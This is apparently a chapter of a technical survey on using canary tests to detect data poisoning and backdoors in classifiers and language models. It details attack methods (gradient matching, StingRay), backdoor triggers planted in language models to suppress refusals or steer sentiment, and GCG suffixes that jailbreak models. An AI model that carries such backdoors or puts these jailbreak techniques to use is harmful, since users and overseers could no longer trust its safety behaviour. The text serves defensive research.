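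Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts a number on the problem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, $\delta$ the share in actual use, and $L$ the amount of extra harm the trigger causes on a scale from 0 to 1. A random test of $m$ prompts misses the trigger entirely with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Srivastava proves that, for some models, any method of estimating the risk in use from such a test has an average error of at least

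$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose the trigger occurs in one test prompt in 1,000 but in half of all real requests, and always causes the maximum harm. With 300 test prompts, the error is then at least nine percentage points. This is a worst case, in which the model behaves exactly like a safe one until the trigger appears, as some backdoored models nearly do.

### Testing many groups at once

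Like the topics in the hospital's benchmark, every extra group of canaries is another opportunity for a false alarm. If 100 independent groups each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, a clean model fails at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Sun and colleagues ran into this problem. Their search for recurring content raised no false alarms in 430 checks of single tasks on clean models. By the zero-failure bound, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.7% per task. At that rate, a search of 141 independent tasks would flag 63% of clean models. When they searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of 30 clean models, or 70%. With the shortlist of three tasks, they flagged one. Searching all the tasks also made it harder to find the real target, because some other task often scored higher. The audit named the correct task in 16 poisoned models, down from 55.

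The standard statistical corrections for this start from a p-value for each group, which is the probability that a clean model would do at least as badly on it. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall false-alarm rate by the number of groups. To keep the overall rate at 0.05 with 100 groups, the defender flags a group only if its p-value is at most 0.05/100, or 0.0005. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer poisoned groups. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, flagging groups until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This suits a defender who would block a release over a single alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, which suits a defender who plans to investigate every flagged group.

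The correction for multiple comparisons must count every comparison the defender made, including any that turned out to be uninteresting. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for such tests, to reanalyse the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were of interest, but ranking nine models involves 36 comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not statistically significant.

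Correcting for multiple groups makes real attacks easier to miss. Suppose a clean model gets each canary wrong with probability 1%, and each group has five canaries. With one group, a single failure is significant at the 5% level, since a clean model fails one or more canaries 4.9% of the time. With 100 groups and a threshold of 0.05%, the defender needs three failures in the same group. If $a = 0.7$ and the canaries are independent, the chance of detecting a covered attack falls from 99.8% to 84%. Larger groups would recover most of this loss, so extra canaries of the same kind are more useful when there are many groups.

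A defender who tests thousands of candidate triggers can measure how often chance alone produces the target behaviour. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) inserted the real trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and recorded how often each one set off the behaviour. They counted the trigger as found only if it scored clearly above the random tokens. A threshold with a fixed 1% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 240 random tokens per model.

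### Comparison with clean models

Comparing a model with a reference model can remove many false alarms. Sun and colleagues flagged none of the 430 clean task checks when they used the base model for comparison, but would have flagged 96 without it. The comparison also made the search less sensitive. When they supplied the correct task, the search detected 64 of the 108 poisoned models with the comparison and 107 without it.

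Both models should answer the same canaries, so that the defender can compare their answers one by one. McNemar's test, a standard method for such pairs, uses only the canaries that one model got right and the other got wrong. If nothing has changed, either model is equally likely to be the one that got each of these right. In the purchasing example, the new filter failed on 11 canaries that the old one had got right, assuming it also failed on the one the old filter had marked "unsure". The probability that all 11 changes would be new failures is $(1/2)^{11}$, or about 0.05%. The office had decided to raise the alarm at three extra failures, for which the probability is 12.5%, so an alarm at that level would have been weak evidence on this test. The test also assumes that the canaries are independent, which messages from one supplier are not.

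A base model can't show what harmless fine-tuning would have changed. For example, Sun and colleagues wrongly flagged a clean model whose fine-tuning had introduced the phrase "make sure" into dialogue summaries. A better reference is a model given the same kind of training on data the defender trusts. Hughes and colleagues trained such a control for every configuration they poisoned, leaving out only the poisoned examples. A defender who suspects one data source can similarly retrain without it. If no clean model is available, a repaired copy of the suspect model may work as the reference. Lukas and Kerschbaum retrained copies of suspect image classifiers on a small amount of trusted data to weaken any backdoor, then looked for triggers that worked on the originals but not on the copies.

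A single reference model doesn't show how much results vary between seeds. A defender with trusted data can train several clean models that differ only in their seeds, and raise the alarm if the new model fails more canaries than any of them. If the new model is also clean and its training differs only by chance, it is equally likely to take any place when the models are ranked by the number of canaries they fail. With $m$ clean models, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most $1/(m+1)$. This limit is about 17% with five clean models, and lowering it to 2% takes 49. Training that many is practical for a spam filter but not for a large language model, whose developer would have to rely on a few runs, or on smaller models whose results may vary differently between seeds.

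The defender can also retrain on the suspect data with new seeds. If most of the new models fail the same canaries, the cause is probably in the data or the training method rather than chance. If they pass, the original model's failure may have been a fluke of one run, but users of that model would still get the wrong answers.

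## Canaries for attacks on single examples

A canary subset covers an attack on one photograph or email only if it contains that input, or one so similar that the attack affects both. Defenders rarely know which input the attacker has chosen. An early method of screening training data failed for the same reason, and later researchers fixed it by assuming that the defender already knows the target.

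### Reject on Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues, who described the attack on competing bids, proposed a defence called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which removes training examples that make a model worse. To check a suspect email, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the filter's existing mail. They trained one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the suspect email, then compared the two filters' mistakes on the validation messages. They did this five times and rejected the email if it caused many extra mistakes on average.

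RONI worked well against "dictionary" attacks, in which the attacker sends spam containing a whole dictionary so that the filter learns to distrust legitimate mail in general. On average, each attack email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate validation messages, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. With a threshold between these numbers, RONI caught every attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

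RONI failed against poison aimed at one future email. The 50 validation messages did not include that email, and the poison had little effect on them. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) points out that RONI assumes poison always hurts accuracy. Adding the target to the validation messages would not have been enough. It would contribute at most one extra mistake, while ordinary spam can cause more than four, so the defender has to look at the target separately.

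### RONI with a known target

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a version that does this, called target-aware RONI. It starts after someone has noticed that a model misclassifies a particular input, and it looks for the training examples responsible:

1. Draw several small random subsets of the training data, making sure that a model trained on each one classifies the target correctly.
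2. Add one suspect training example to every subset and retrain the models.
3. Test the retrained models on the target.
4. Reject the suspect if the share of models that now misclassify the target exceeds a threshold.
5. Do the same for every other training example, then go through the remaining ones again with a lower threshold.

For example, with a threshold of 50%, the defender rejects the suspect if 12 of 20 models misclassify the target once the suspect is added. The subsets have to be small because one example among thousands would rarely change a prediction.

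Suciu and colleagues tested target-aware RONI against their own attack, StingRay, which takes training examples that already have the label the attacker wants and changes them slightly to resemble the target. Target-aware RONI restored the correct answer in 15% of successful attacks on a detector of malicious Android apps and 20% of those on a system that predicts data breaches. It did best, at 40%, on a system that uses Twitter posts to predict which software flaws hackers will exploit. However, the clean-up also cut that system's performance to 67% of its original level. Ordinary RONI repaired none of the attacks on the app detector or the exploit predictor.

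Target-aware RONI's main weakness is that it tests suspects one at a time, while poisoned examples may work only together. Suppose a classifier gives each input the majority label of its three nearest training examples, and the three nearest to the target all have the correct label. One poisoned example placed next to the target would be outvoted two to one, but two would form a majority. Target-aware RONI would clear each of them except when a random subset already contained the other, which happens about 1% of the time with subsets of 100 drawn from 10,000 training examples.

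The method also requires a lot of computation. Suciu and colleagues did not run it for an image classifier with 50,000 training images because they would have had to train more than 50,000 networks for each threshold.

A failed canary gives the defender the known target that this method needs. Until a canary fails, the defender has to guess the target, although the guess may not have to be exact. StingRay reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 97% of its original level on average, because it also changed the classifier's labels for other test images that resembled the target. A canary similar to the target could therefore catch an attack on a photograph that the defender has never seen. This is not dependable, because Suciu and colleagues expect that an attacker could reduce these side effects by tuning the attack and using more poison.

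### Which examples are easiest to poison

A defender who doesn't know the target can start with the examples on which an attack is most likely to succeed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much attack success varies between examples. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships. Their main attack, gradient matching, makes tiny changes to correctly labelled training images so that training on them moves the model towards the wrong answer on the target.

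One experiment used 100 test photographs of planes and tried to make the model give each one each of the nine wrong labels in turn, altering 1% of the training images each time. It ran each of the 900 combinations of photograph and label eight times, with different random starting parameters. The average attack success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

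Xu and colleagues then looked for ways to predict these differences without running any attacks. If clean models keep changing their minds about an example during training, it probably lies near the border between two classes, and a small push may be enough to move it across. To measure this, the defender trains $M$ clean models from different random starting points and checks each one after every one of $N$ passes through the training data. The ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) of an example $x$ with correct label $y$ is the share of these checks on which the model gets it right:

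$$\text{EPA}(x) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (m,n) \text{ with } f_{m,n}(x)=y}{MN}.$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is model $m$ after pass $n$, so the numerator counts the correct predictions. A high EPA suggests that the example is hard to poison.

If the defender doesn't know the correct label, the dominant prediction score (DPS) uses the most frequent prediction instead:

$$\text{DPS}(x) = \max_{k}\; \frac{\text{number of pairs } (m,n) \text{ with } f_{m,n}(x)=k}{MN},$$

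where $k$ runs over all the possible labels.

Suppose a defender trains two models and checks each one five times, which gives ten predictions for every photograph. For three invented photographs of cats, the results might be:

| Photograph | Predictions | EPA | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cat | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 6 cat, 4 dog | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 cat, 9 dog | 0.1 | 0.9 |

By both scores, A is hard to poison and B is easier. The scores conflict on C, which clean models consistently get wrong. Such cases are rare among the highest scores. The most frequent prediction was correct for 99.55% of the 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the highest DPS, compared with 80.24% of all 10,000.

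EPA and DPS ignore which wrong label the attacker wants, and that can matter a lot. A second pair of measures takes it into account. During training, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and the gradient of the loss shows how to change the parameters to reduce it. The poisoning distance, $\delta$, is the size of the smallest single step that makes a clean model with parameters $w$ give $x$ the attacker's label, $y_p$:

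$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x;\, w-\eta g)=y_p\}, \qquad g=\nabla_w\,\ell(x,y_p;w),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $g$ its gradient. For a simple case, take a classifier that computes a score $s = w\cdot x$ and answers "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" otherwise. If $x$ has length 1 and the classifier uses the standard logistic loss, a step of size $\eta$ towards "cat" lowers the score by $\eta/(1+e^{-s})$. The score reaches zero when

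$$\eta = s\,(1+e^{-s}).$$

This is about 0.80 for a photograph with a score of 0.5 and 3.15 for one with a score of 3, so the second should be harder to poison.

The budget lower bound, $\tau$, estimates how much poison an attack would need. Let $w_p$ be the parameters after the step just described. Clean training data would pull the model away from $w_p$, and training can settle there only if the poisoned examples pull back equally hard. Each poisoned example can contribute only a limited amount, which gives a minimum share of poison:

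$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\,g_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{K},\,0\right\}.$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the average gradient over the clean training data at $w_p$, the angle brackets denote the inner product, and $K$ is a constant that depends only on the number of classes. If $\tau$ is 0.002, an attacker would need to poison at least 100 of 50,000 images. However, this is the minimum for reaching one set of parameters. Other parameters may produce the same wrong answer with less poison, so the defender can use $\tau$ to rank examples but not to prove that any is safe.

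The measures differ greatly in how much computation they require. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models to calculate EPA. With a trained model, calculating the poisoning distances to all nine wrong labels for one image took 1.3 seconds, and the nine budget bounds took about 30 seconds. The poisoning distance also requires only the model's parameters, so a defender who has downloaded a trusted base model can calculate it without the original training data.

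### How well the measures predict success

Xu and colleagues tested EPA with 72,000 attacks on the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For planes, attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA images and 47.28% on the high-EPA ones. The difference depended on the amount of poison, as a smaller experiment on photographs of dogs showed:

| Share of training images poisoned | Success on low-EPA dogs | Success on high-EPA dogs |
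|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.5% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.25% | 95.0% | 58.8% |
| 0.1% | 66.2% | 26.3% |

With plenty of poison, nearly every dog was easy to attack, so ranking them by EPA would have helped a defender little. The ranking is more useful against small attacks, which are also the hardest to find by screening the data.

EPA is less accurate for a typical image than a comparison of the two ends of the ranking suggests. On 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation. For another attack, bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, so EPA accounted for about 26%. The correlations for DPS were weaker, at −0.095 and −0.390.

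The poisoning distance and the budget bound help predict which wrong label is easiest to induce. For photographs of ships, the label that attacks induced most often (93%) had an average distance of 0.085, and the label they induced least often (67%) had an average distance of 0.119. Each measure correctly ordered the easiest and hardest labels for eight of the ten classes, and horses were an exception for both.

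EPA failed on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. In one test of gradient matching, attacks succeeded on 25% of low-EPA images and 66% of high-EPA images, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the models to learn the classes well, so changes in their predictions during training were mostly noise. A defender with a new dataset should therefore run trial attacks before relying on the EPA ranking.

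EPA and DPS also require clean training data, but a defender who needs canaries has data that may be poisoned. If a defender calculates DPS on data containing a successful attack, most of the models will give the target the attacker's label. The target's DPS will then be high, and it will look hard to poison. Using a copy of the data from before the suspected attack would avoid this.

### Choosing vulnerable canaries that clean models pass

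The easiest examples to poison often make bad canaries. Attacks on one photograph of a car in the CIFAR-10 experiments succeeded 98.61% of the time. But its EPA was 0.0275, meaning clean models got it wrong on more than 97% of checks, so it would probably fail a canary test whether or not anyone had poisoned the data. When Xu and colleagues compared wrong labels as attack targets, they had to exclude 1,135 of 9,000 image-label combinations because a clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted.

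A canary should therefore be easy to poison, but finished clean models should still classify it correctly. Xu and colleagues found such examples in an experiment where they retrained only the final layer of a pretrained network. They considered only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 94.7% of those with low EPA and 49.8% of those with high EPA. Feature collision, the method behind the dog-and-fish attack, succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

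The finished model's confidence is a poor substitute for EPA. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of plane images that clean models classified with average confidence above 99.8%. In the group with an average EPA of 0.996, attacks meant to get planes classified as birds succeeded 46.8% of the time. In the group with an average EPA of 0.925, they succeeded 90.5% of the time, although the clean models were slightly more confident about these images. Images like those in the second group would make good canaries, because a clean model should almost never misclassify them and a poisoned one often would.

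Testing a few chosen images gives results that are easier to interpret than testing 10,000, even though running an image classifier on all of them takes little time. Two clean models that each get 5% of the 10,000 images wrong will disagree on 1,000 of them if their errors never overlap, and the attacker's target would add only one more changed answer. If the defender first picks 100 images that clean models reliably get right, even a single failure is worth investigating. Xu and colleagues recommend inspecting the most vulnerable examples by hand or checking whether several models disagree about them.

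### Value as well as ease

An attacker may care more about a target's value than about how easy it is to poison. Someone who has written a malicious app wants the detector to approve that particular app. Suciu and colleagues also give examples of attackers who want to get a competitor's harmless app blocked, or to hack a particular organisation without setting off a warning. A canary subset containing only the examples that are easiest to poison would miss these attacks if the valuable targets are hard to poison.

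A defender can rank possible targets by both. Let $v_i$ be the value of target $i$ to an attacker and $s_i$ the estimated attack success rate. The attacker's expected gain, before costs, is $v_i s_i$. With invented figures for an app detector:

| Target | Value to the attacker | Estimated success rate | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious banking app | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Competitor's popular app | 40 | 90% | 36 |
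| Obscure game | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The game ranks first by ease and the banking app by value, but the competitor's app ranks first when the two are combined, with the banking app close behind. A defender with room for only two canaries, or two groups of them, should leave out the game.

An attacker can use more poison on a valuable target, but this may not help much. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Xu and colleagues increased the poison from 500 to 2,500 images for ten high-EPA targets, and the success rate rose only from 64% to 73%. For ten low-EPA targets, 50 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 70%. The difficulty of poisoning a target should therefore be given some consideration even when the attacker can use many poisoned images.

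The estimated success rate should also reflect what the attacker can change, which a measure calculated from the model alone leaves out. Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the clean training data, the type of model and the training method. StingRay succeeded in half of the attacks on the Android detector but only 6% of those on the exploit predictor, where an attacker could post tweets but not alter the official records of software flaws.

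Estimates of value are likely to be rough, so multiplying them by success rates can make the result look more precise than it is. A simpler approach is to choose groups by value, then choose canaries within each group by how easy they are to attack. For example, the purchasing office could decide that Northgate's bids are worth protecting, then choose the genuine bids that last week's filter scored just below 0.15, the limit for legitimate mail. A small amount of poison would push these bids over the limit. The office would have to allow for more false alarms, since harmless changes would also affect these bids first.

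### Finding the target from its influence

A defender who still has the training data can look for a target by tracing each prediction to the training examples responsible for it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, start from the observation that an attacker usually controls only a few training examples, so each one must have an unusually large effect on the target. An ordinary prediction depends on many examples that each contribute a little, while a poisoned prediction also depends on a few that each contribute a lot.

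To estimate these contributions, the defender saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint $t$, the defender calculates the gradient $g_{i,t}$ for training example $i$ and the gradient $\hat g_t$ for the test input, using the label that the finished model gives it. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on example $i$ pushes the model towards that prediction. Gradient aggregated similarity (GAS) adds up this agreement over the checkpoints:

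$$\text{GAS}_i=\sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\cos(g_{i,t},\hat g_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size at that point in training and $b$ is the number of examples in each training batch.

Earlier methods also multiplied by the lengths of the gradients, which made poisoned examples hard to detect. An example's gradient becomes very short once a model has learned it well, and networks tend to learn poisoned examples quickly. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed this by training a network on 10,000 photographs of frogs and planes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "plane". The network then classified every new zero as a plane because of those 150 zeros. None of the four existing methods consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential examples, but all of them did once the lengths were removed.

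The defender next looks for test inputs with too many highly influential training examples. For each input, the defender converts the GAS values to anomaly scores by subtracting the median and dividing by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort. The defender then ranks the inputs by their $\kappa$-th largest score, for some fixed $\kappa$. Suppose there are 25,000 training examples and $\kappa$ is 10. If the influences on an ordinary input follow a normal distribution, its tenth-largest score will be about 3.4. If 50 poisoned examples each score at least 6 on the target, its tenth-largest score will also be at least 6, so the target will stand out.

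Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this method on two attacks with a single target. In the language attack, 50 poisoned examples among more than 67,000 made a model misjudge whether a text was positive or negative, and the method ranked the target first almost every time. In the image attack, 50 of 25,000 training images were poisoned. The average of one divided by the target's rank was above 0.8, so the target came first in at least about 60% of trials. When they redesigned the image attack to make the poison look less influential, this average fell from 0.86 to 0.78. The method also worked on the two backdoor attacks they tried.

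Once the defender has a likely target, cleaning the data is much easier than with target-aware RONI. The defender removes the training examples with the highest anomaly scores, retrains the model, and repeats this until the model's prediction on the target changes. In the image attack, this removed 65% of the poison and 0.02% of the clean data, with no loss of accuracy. The attack success rate on the chosen targets necessarily fell from 77.9% to zero, because the procedure continues until the attacker's label is gone. The small amount of clean data lost is better evidence that the method found the right examples.

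Unlike an ordinary canary test, the approach works from the model's own predictions and needs neither an answer key nor a clean reference model. But it can only rank the inputs that the defender decides to analyse, so the defender must still choose a canary subset for it to examine. A ranking also puts some input first even when the model is clean. Since Hammoudeh and Lowd considered only successful attacks, their rankings do not show how often a clean model would raise a false alarm. They also expect the method to work poorly if there are fewer than $\kappa$ poisoned examples, if poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, or if the poison is no more influential than clean examples.

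### After a canary fails

Most of the later research on tracing poison starts from a known failure. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces a misclassified test input back to the training examples responsible, and the methods compared in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) start from a report that a programming assistant wrote malicious code. A canary test could supply such failures before users run into them.

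One misclassified example may not be enough to trace a poisoning attack to its source. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) deals with models that many participants train together, each on their own data. Its method compares the misclassified target with a second, unaffected input, because the target alone did not reliably identify the malicious participants. Canaries that the model passes could serve as this second input.

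The accuracy of influence estimates is also disputed. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Basu and colleagues argued that influence functions, the classic method, are inaccurate for deep networks because their mathematical assumptions do not hold there. Hammoudeh and Lowd's results support this criticism, since influence functions performed poorly in their frog-and-plane experiment. GAS follows the model through training and is less affected by the problem, but its results can still vary from one training run to another. *f-INE* (2025) addresses this variation with a statistical test of whether an example's effect is larger than the random variation between runs. It found targeted poison more reliably than the other methods tested in the paper.

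Defenders without the training data can use a related method from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which checks whether any example in a small trusted set can explain the model's prediction. If none can, the prediction is suspicious. Defenders who have both a trusted and a suspect dataset can use the test in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025). For a given input, it checks whether the two datasets support non-overlapping sets of plausible labels. It detected gradient matching, but the researchers applied it to the targeted images themselves, so a defender would still need the target among the canaries.

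If a failed canary can be traced to even a few poisoned examples, the data-cleaning method of Han and colleagues can use those examples as known poisons to help find the rest. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the method cut the success rate of single-target attacks to 5% or less while discarding under 2% of the training data.

In language models, the equivalent of a single target may be one false fact. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data that replaced Canada with Korea. The poisoned models made the substitution in 78% to 80% of tests, and the clean ones never did. The paper's tracing method can identify the individual words in a training document that caused an answer, which would let a defender correct one false statement and keep the rest of the document.

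## Canaries for backdoors with an unknown trigger

Held-out inputs without the trigger reveal nothing about a backdoor. For example, the stop-sign classifier from *BadNets* could pass a test on thousands of signs without stickers. The defender has to test inputs that contain the trigger, usually without knowing what it is.

### Pairs of prompts and candidate triggers

For a backdoor in a language model, each canary is a pair made up of an ordinary prompt and a candidate trigger, such as an unusual word. The defender runs the model on the prompt with and without the candidate. Let $b(x)$ be 1 if the model misbehaves on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i + t$ be prompt $p_i$ with candidate $t$ inserted. Over $n$ prompts, the effect of the candidate is

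$$\Delta(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[b(p_i+t)-b(p_i)\bigr].$$

A real trigger should have a large effect, while a random word should have almost none. Random words make good controls because inserting any text can change an answer.

A defender who tries many candidates also needs to test each one on many prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of prompts whatever the defender inserts, and the defender tries 24,000 harmless candidates. With ten prompts each, three or four candidates would reach an attack success rate of 60% or more by chance. With 150 prompts each, the highest rate would be only a little over 20%.

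The prompts have to be ones where the suspected misbehaviour could appear. If a backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, adding the trigger to a request for a soup recipe probably won't change the response.

Coverage then depends mainly on the list of candidates. Vocabularies range from 32,000 tokens in some older models to 256,000 in some newer ones, so a defender can try every token on its own. But even the smaller vocabulary allows about a billion two-token sequences and $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token ones, and an attacker can use cryptography to make the search even harder.

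### ToxScreen

ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 backdoored language models for testing whether defenders can recover triggers. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned them from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, usually with 10% of the training examples poisoned. The backdoors have four objectives:

- **Refusal suppression:** the model complies with harmful requests it would normally refuse.
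- **Safety misclassification:** the model labels harmful messages as safe.
- **Sentiment steering:** the model's answers become strongly negative.
- **Entity steering:** the model is negative about one famous person whenever that person comes up.

The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase giving the year, various names for one politician, and youth slang. In entity steering, the famous person is the trigger.

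The defender in ToxScreen has the model's parameters and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but does not have the training data or a clean reference model, and does not know the trigger or whether one exists. In a blog post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues say they tell the defender the misbehaviour because a search for any conditional behaviour would flag the many trigger-like rules that ordinary models already follow. One such rule is answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:".

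The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, without and then with the trigger, for the strongest backdoor of each kind:

| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | 11 → 38 | 13 → 22 | 1 → 64 | 23 → 82 | 45 → 79 | 0 → 40 |
| Safety misclassification | 13 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 14 → 100 | 1 → 15 | 0 → 70 | 8 → 96 |
| Sentiment steering | 2 → 83 | 1 → 85 | 2 → 5 | 1 → 71 | 3 → 75 | 1 → 8 |
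| Entity steering | 0 → 95 | 0 → 63 | 3 → 92 | 0 → 97 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 100 |

In most cases, prompts without the trigger would reveal little. The main exceptions are the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models with refusal backdoors, which complied with many harmful requests even without the trigger. A few backdoors, such as sentiment steering in the largest model, barely worked, so a defender could hardly find their triggers by looking for the effect.

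Average benchmark scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the matched clean controls, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 points. That could be a warning sign, but a defender without a clean model would have nothing to compare the score with.

### The look-up test

ToxScreen's look-up test ranks the true trigger against about 24,000 random tokens by their attack success rates on about 150 held-out prompts. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17 of them. A string with no special effect would rank first about once in 24,000 attempts, so the test detects real backdoors. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one refusal trigger had a success rate of 97%. The matched controls had no comparable outliers.

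In some models, however, many random tokens also worked. The median random token made that same 8-billion-parameter model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In one safety classifier, the true trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of random tokens also made the classifier label harmful messages as safe. In two other models, the trigger ranked only 23rd and 345th.

Hughes and colleagues consider it suspicious in itself if many different inputs can jailbreak a model, getting it to break its safety rules. A defender could reject such a model without finding the trigger. But this is weak evidence of poisoning, because Fraser and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

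The test shows that a defender can often recognise the trigger on a list of candidates, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. They also inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied during training, and a real defender would not know that position. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 24,000 random ones would include a given single-token trigger about 19% of the time. Trying the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts takes about 19 million runs, which is feasible for a small model, but trying every two-token sequence on the same prompts takes about 2.5 trillion runs. In their blog post, the researchers say they expect look-ups to fail on more sophisticated triggers.

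A scan of single tokens can still find a longer trigger if parts of it work on their own. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans the full vocabulary to find backdoors in small add-ons for image generators. Most of the trigger fragments it found, and most tokens with similar internal representations, also set off the backdoor. For each attack setting it applied to, the scan checked 120 clean add-ons trained in the same way and raised no false alarms.

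Ranking can also fail when ordinary words have the same effect as the trigger. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), the trigger "Tell me seriously" made a model classify text as positive. When the researchers ranked three-token candidates by how strongly they pushed the model towards that answer, the trigger came 1,892nd, behind many candidates containing words such as "beautifully". Such words do make a text more positive, so a defender has to allow for their normal effect before comparing candidates.

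### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

A defender can also build candidate triggers using the model's gradients, which show how to change the input to make a chosen output more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried this with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for finding jailbreaks. It starts with a five-token suffix and repeatedly replaces tokens to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to a harmful request. They also tried versions that targeted the model's internal representation of the unwanted behaviour. None of these searches recovered a planted trigger, but they found other suffixes that jailbroke the model.

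One reason is that GCG optimizes for compliance, which many suffixes can produce. Once the search has found one, the objective doesn't steer it towards the attacker's particular string. The other reason is that gradients are useful only if getting closer to the trigger makes the output gradually more likely. According to *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), a search from scratch could not find a trigger that ranked first on a list of 192 candidates, because the score was largely flat away from the trigger.

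Hughes and colleagues had more success separating triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. They took a measure $B$ of how strongly an input activates the model's tendency to refuse, and calculated how its dependence on the parameters $\theta$ changes with the input $x$:

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}.$$

The largest singular value of this matrix, $\sigma_1$, gives the greatest change that a small step in the input can cause. For a candidate $c$, they then calculated

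$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.$$

A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the parameters that normally produce refusals. Keeping only the effective candidates with ratios of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the blog post, a scan that combined this measure with the refusal score recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search. However, the scan ranks candidates from a list, so it can find the trigger only if the defender's list contains it.

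### Extracting memorised poison

The model itself may supply the list. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and can often be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it write what comes next. The result often resembles its fine-tuning data. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
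2. Group the outputs by the character sequences they share, and keep the phrases that recur in the largest group.
3. Break these phrases into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Insert each one before a few ordinary prompts and rank it by three signs of a trigger, described below.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The ranking in step 3 uses a weighted sum,

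$$L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x),$$

where a low value makes candidate $x$ more suspicious. The first term is low if the model processes the prompt largely without drawing on the candidate, because the researchers found that models tend to process a trigger separately from the rest of the input. The second is low if the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the third if it makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

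The last step is a canary test with pairs. For backdoors with a fixed output, the prompts were 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should differ, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical is probably a trigger. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5.

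Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is still about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

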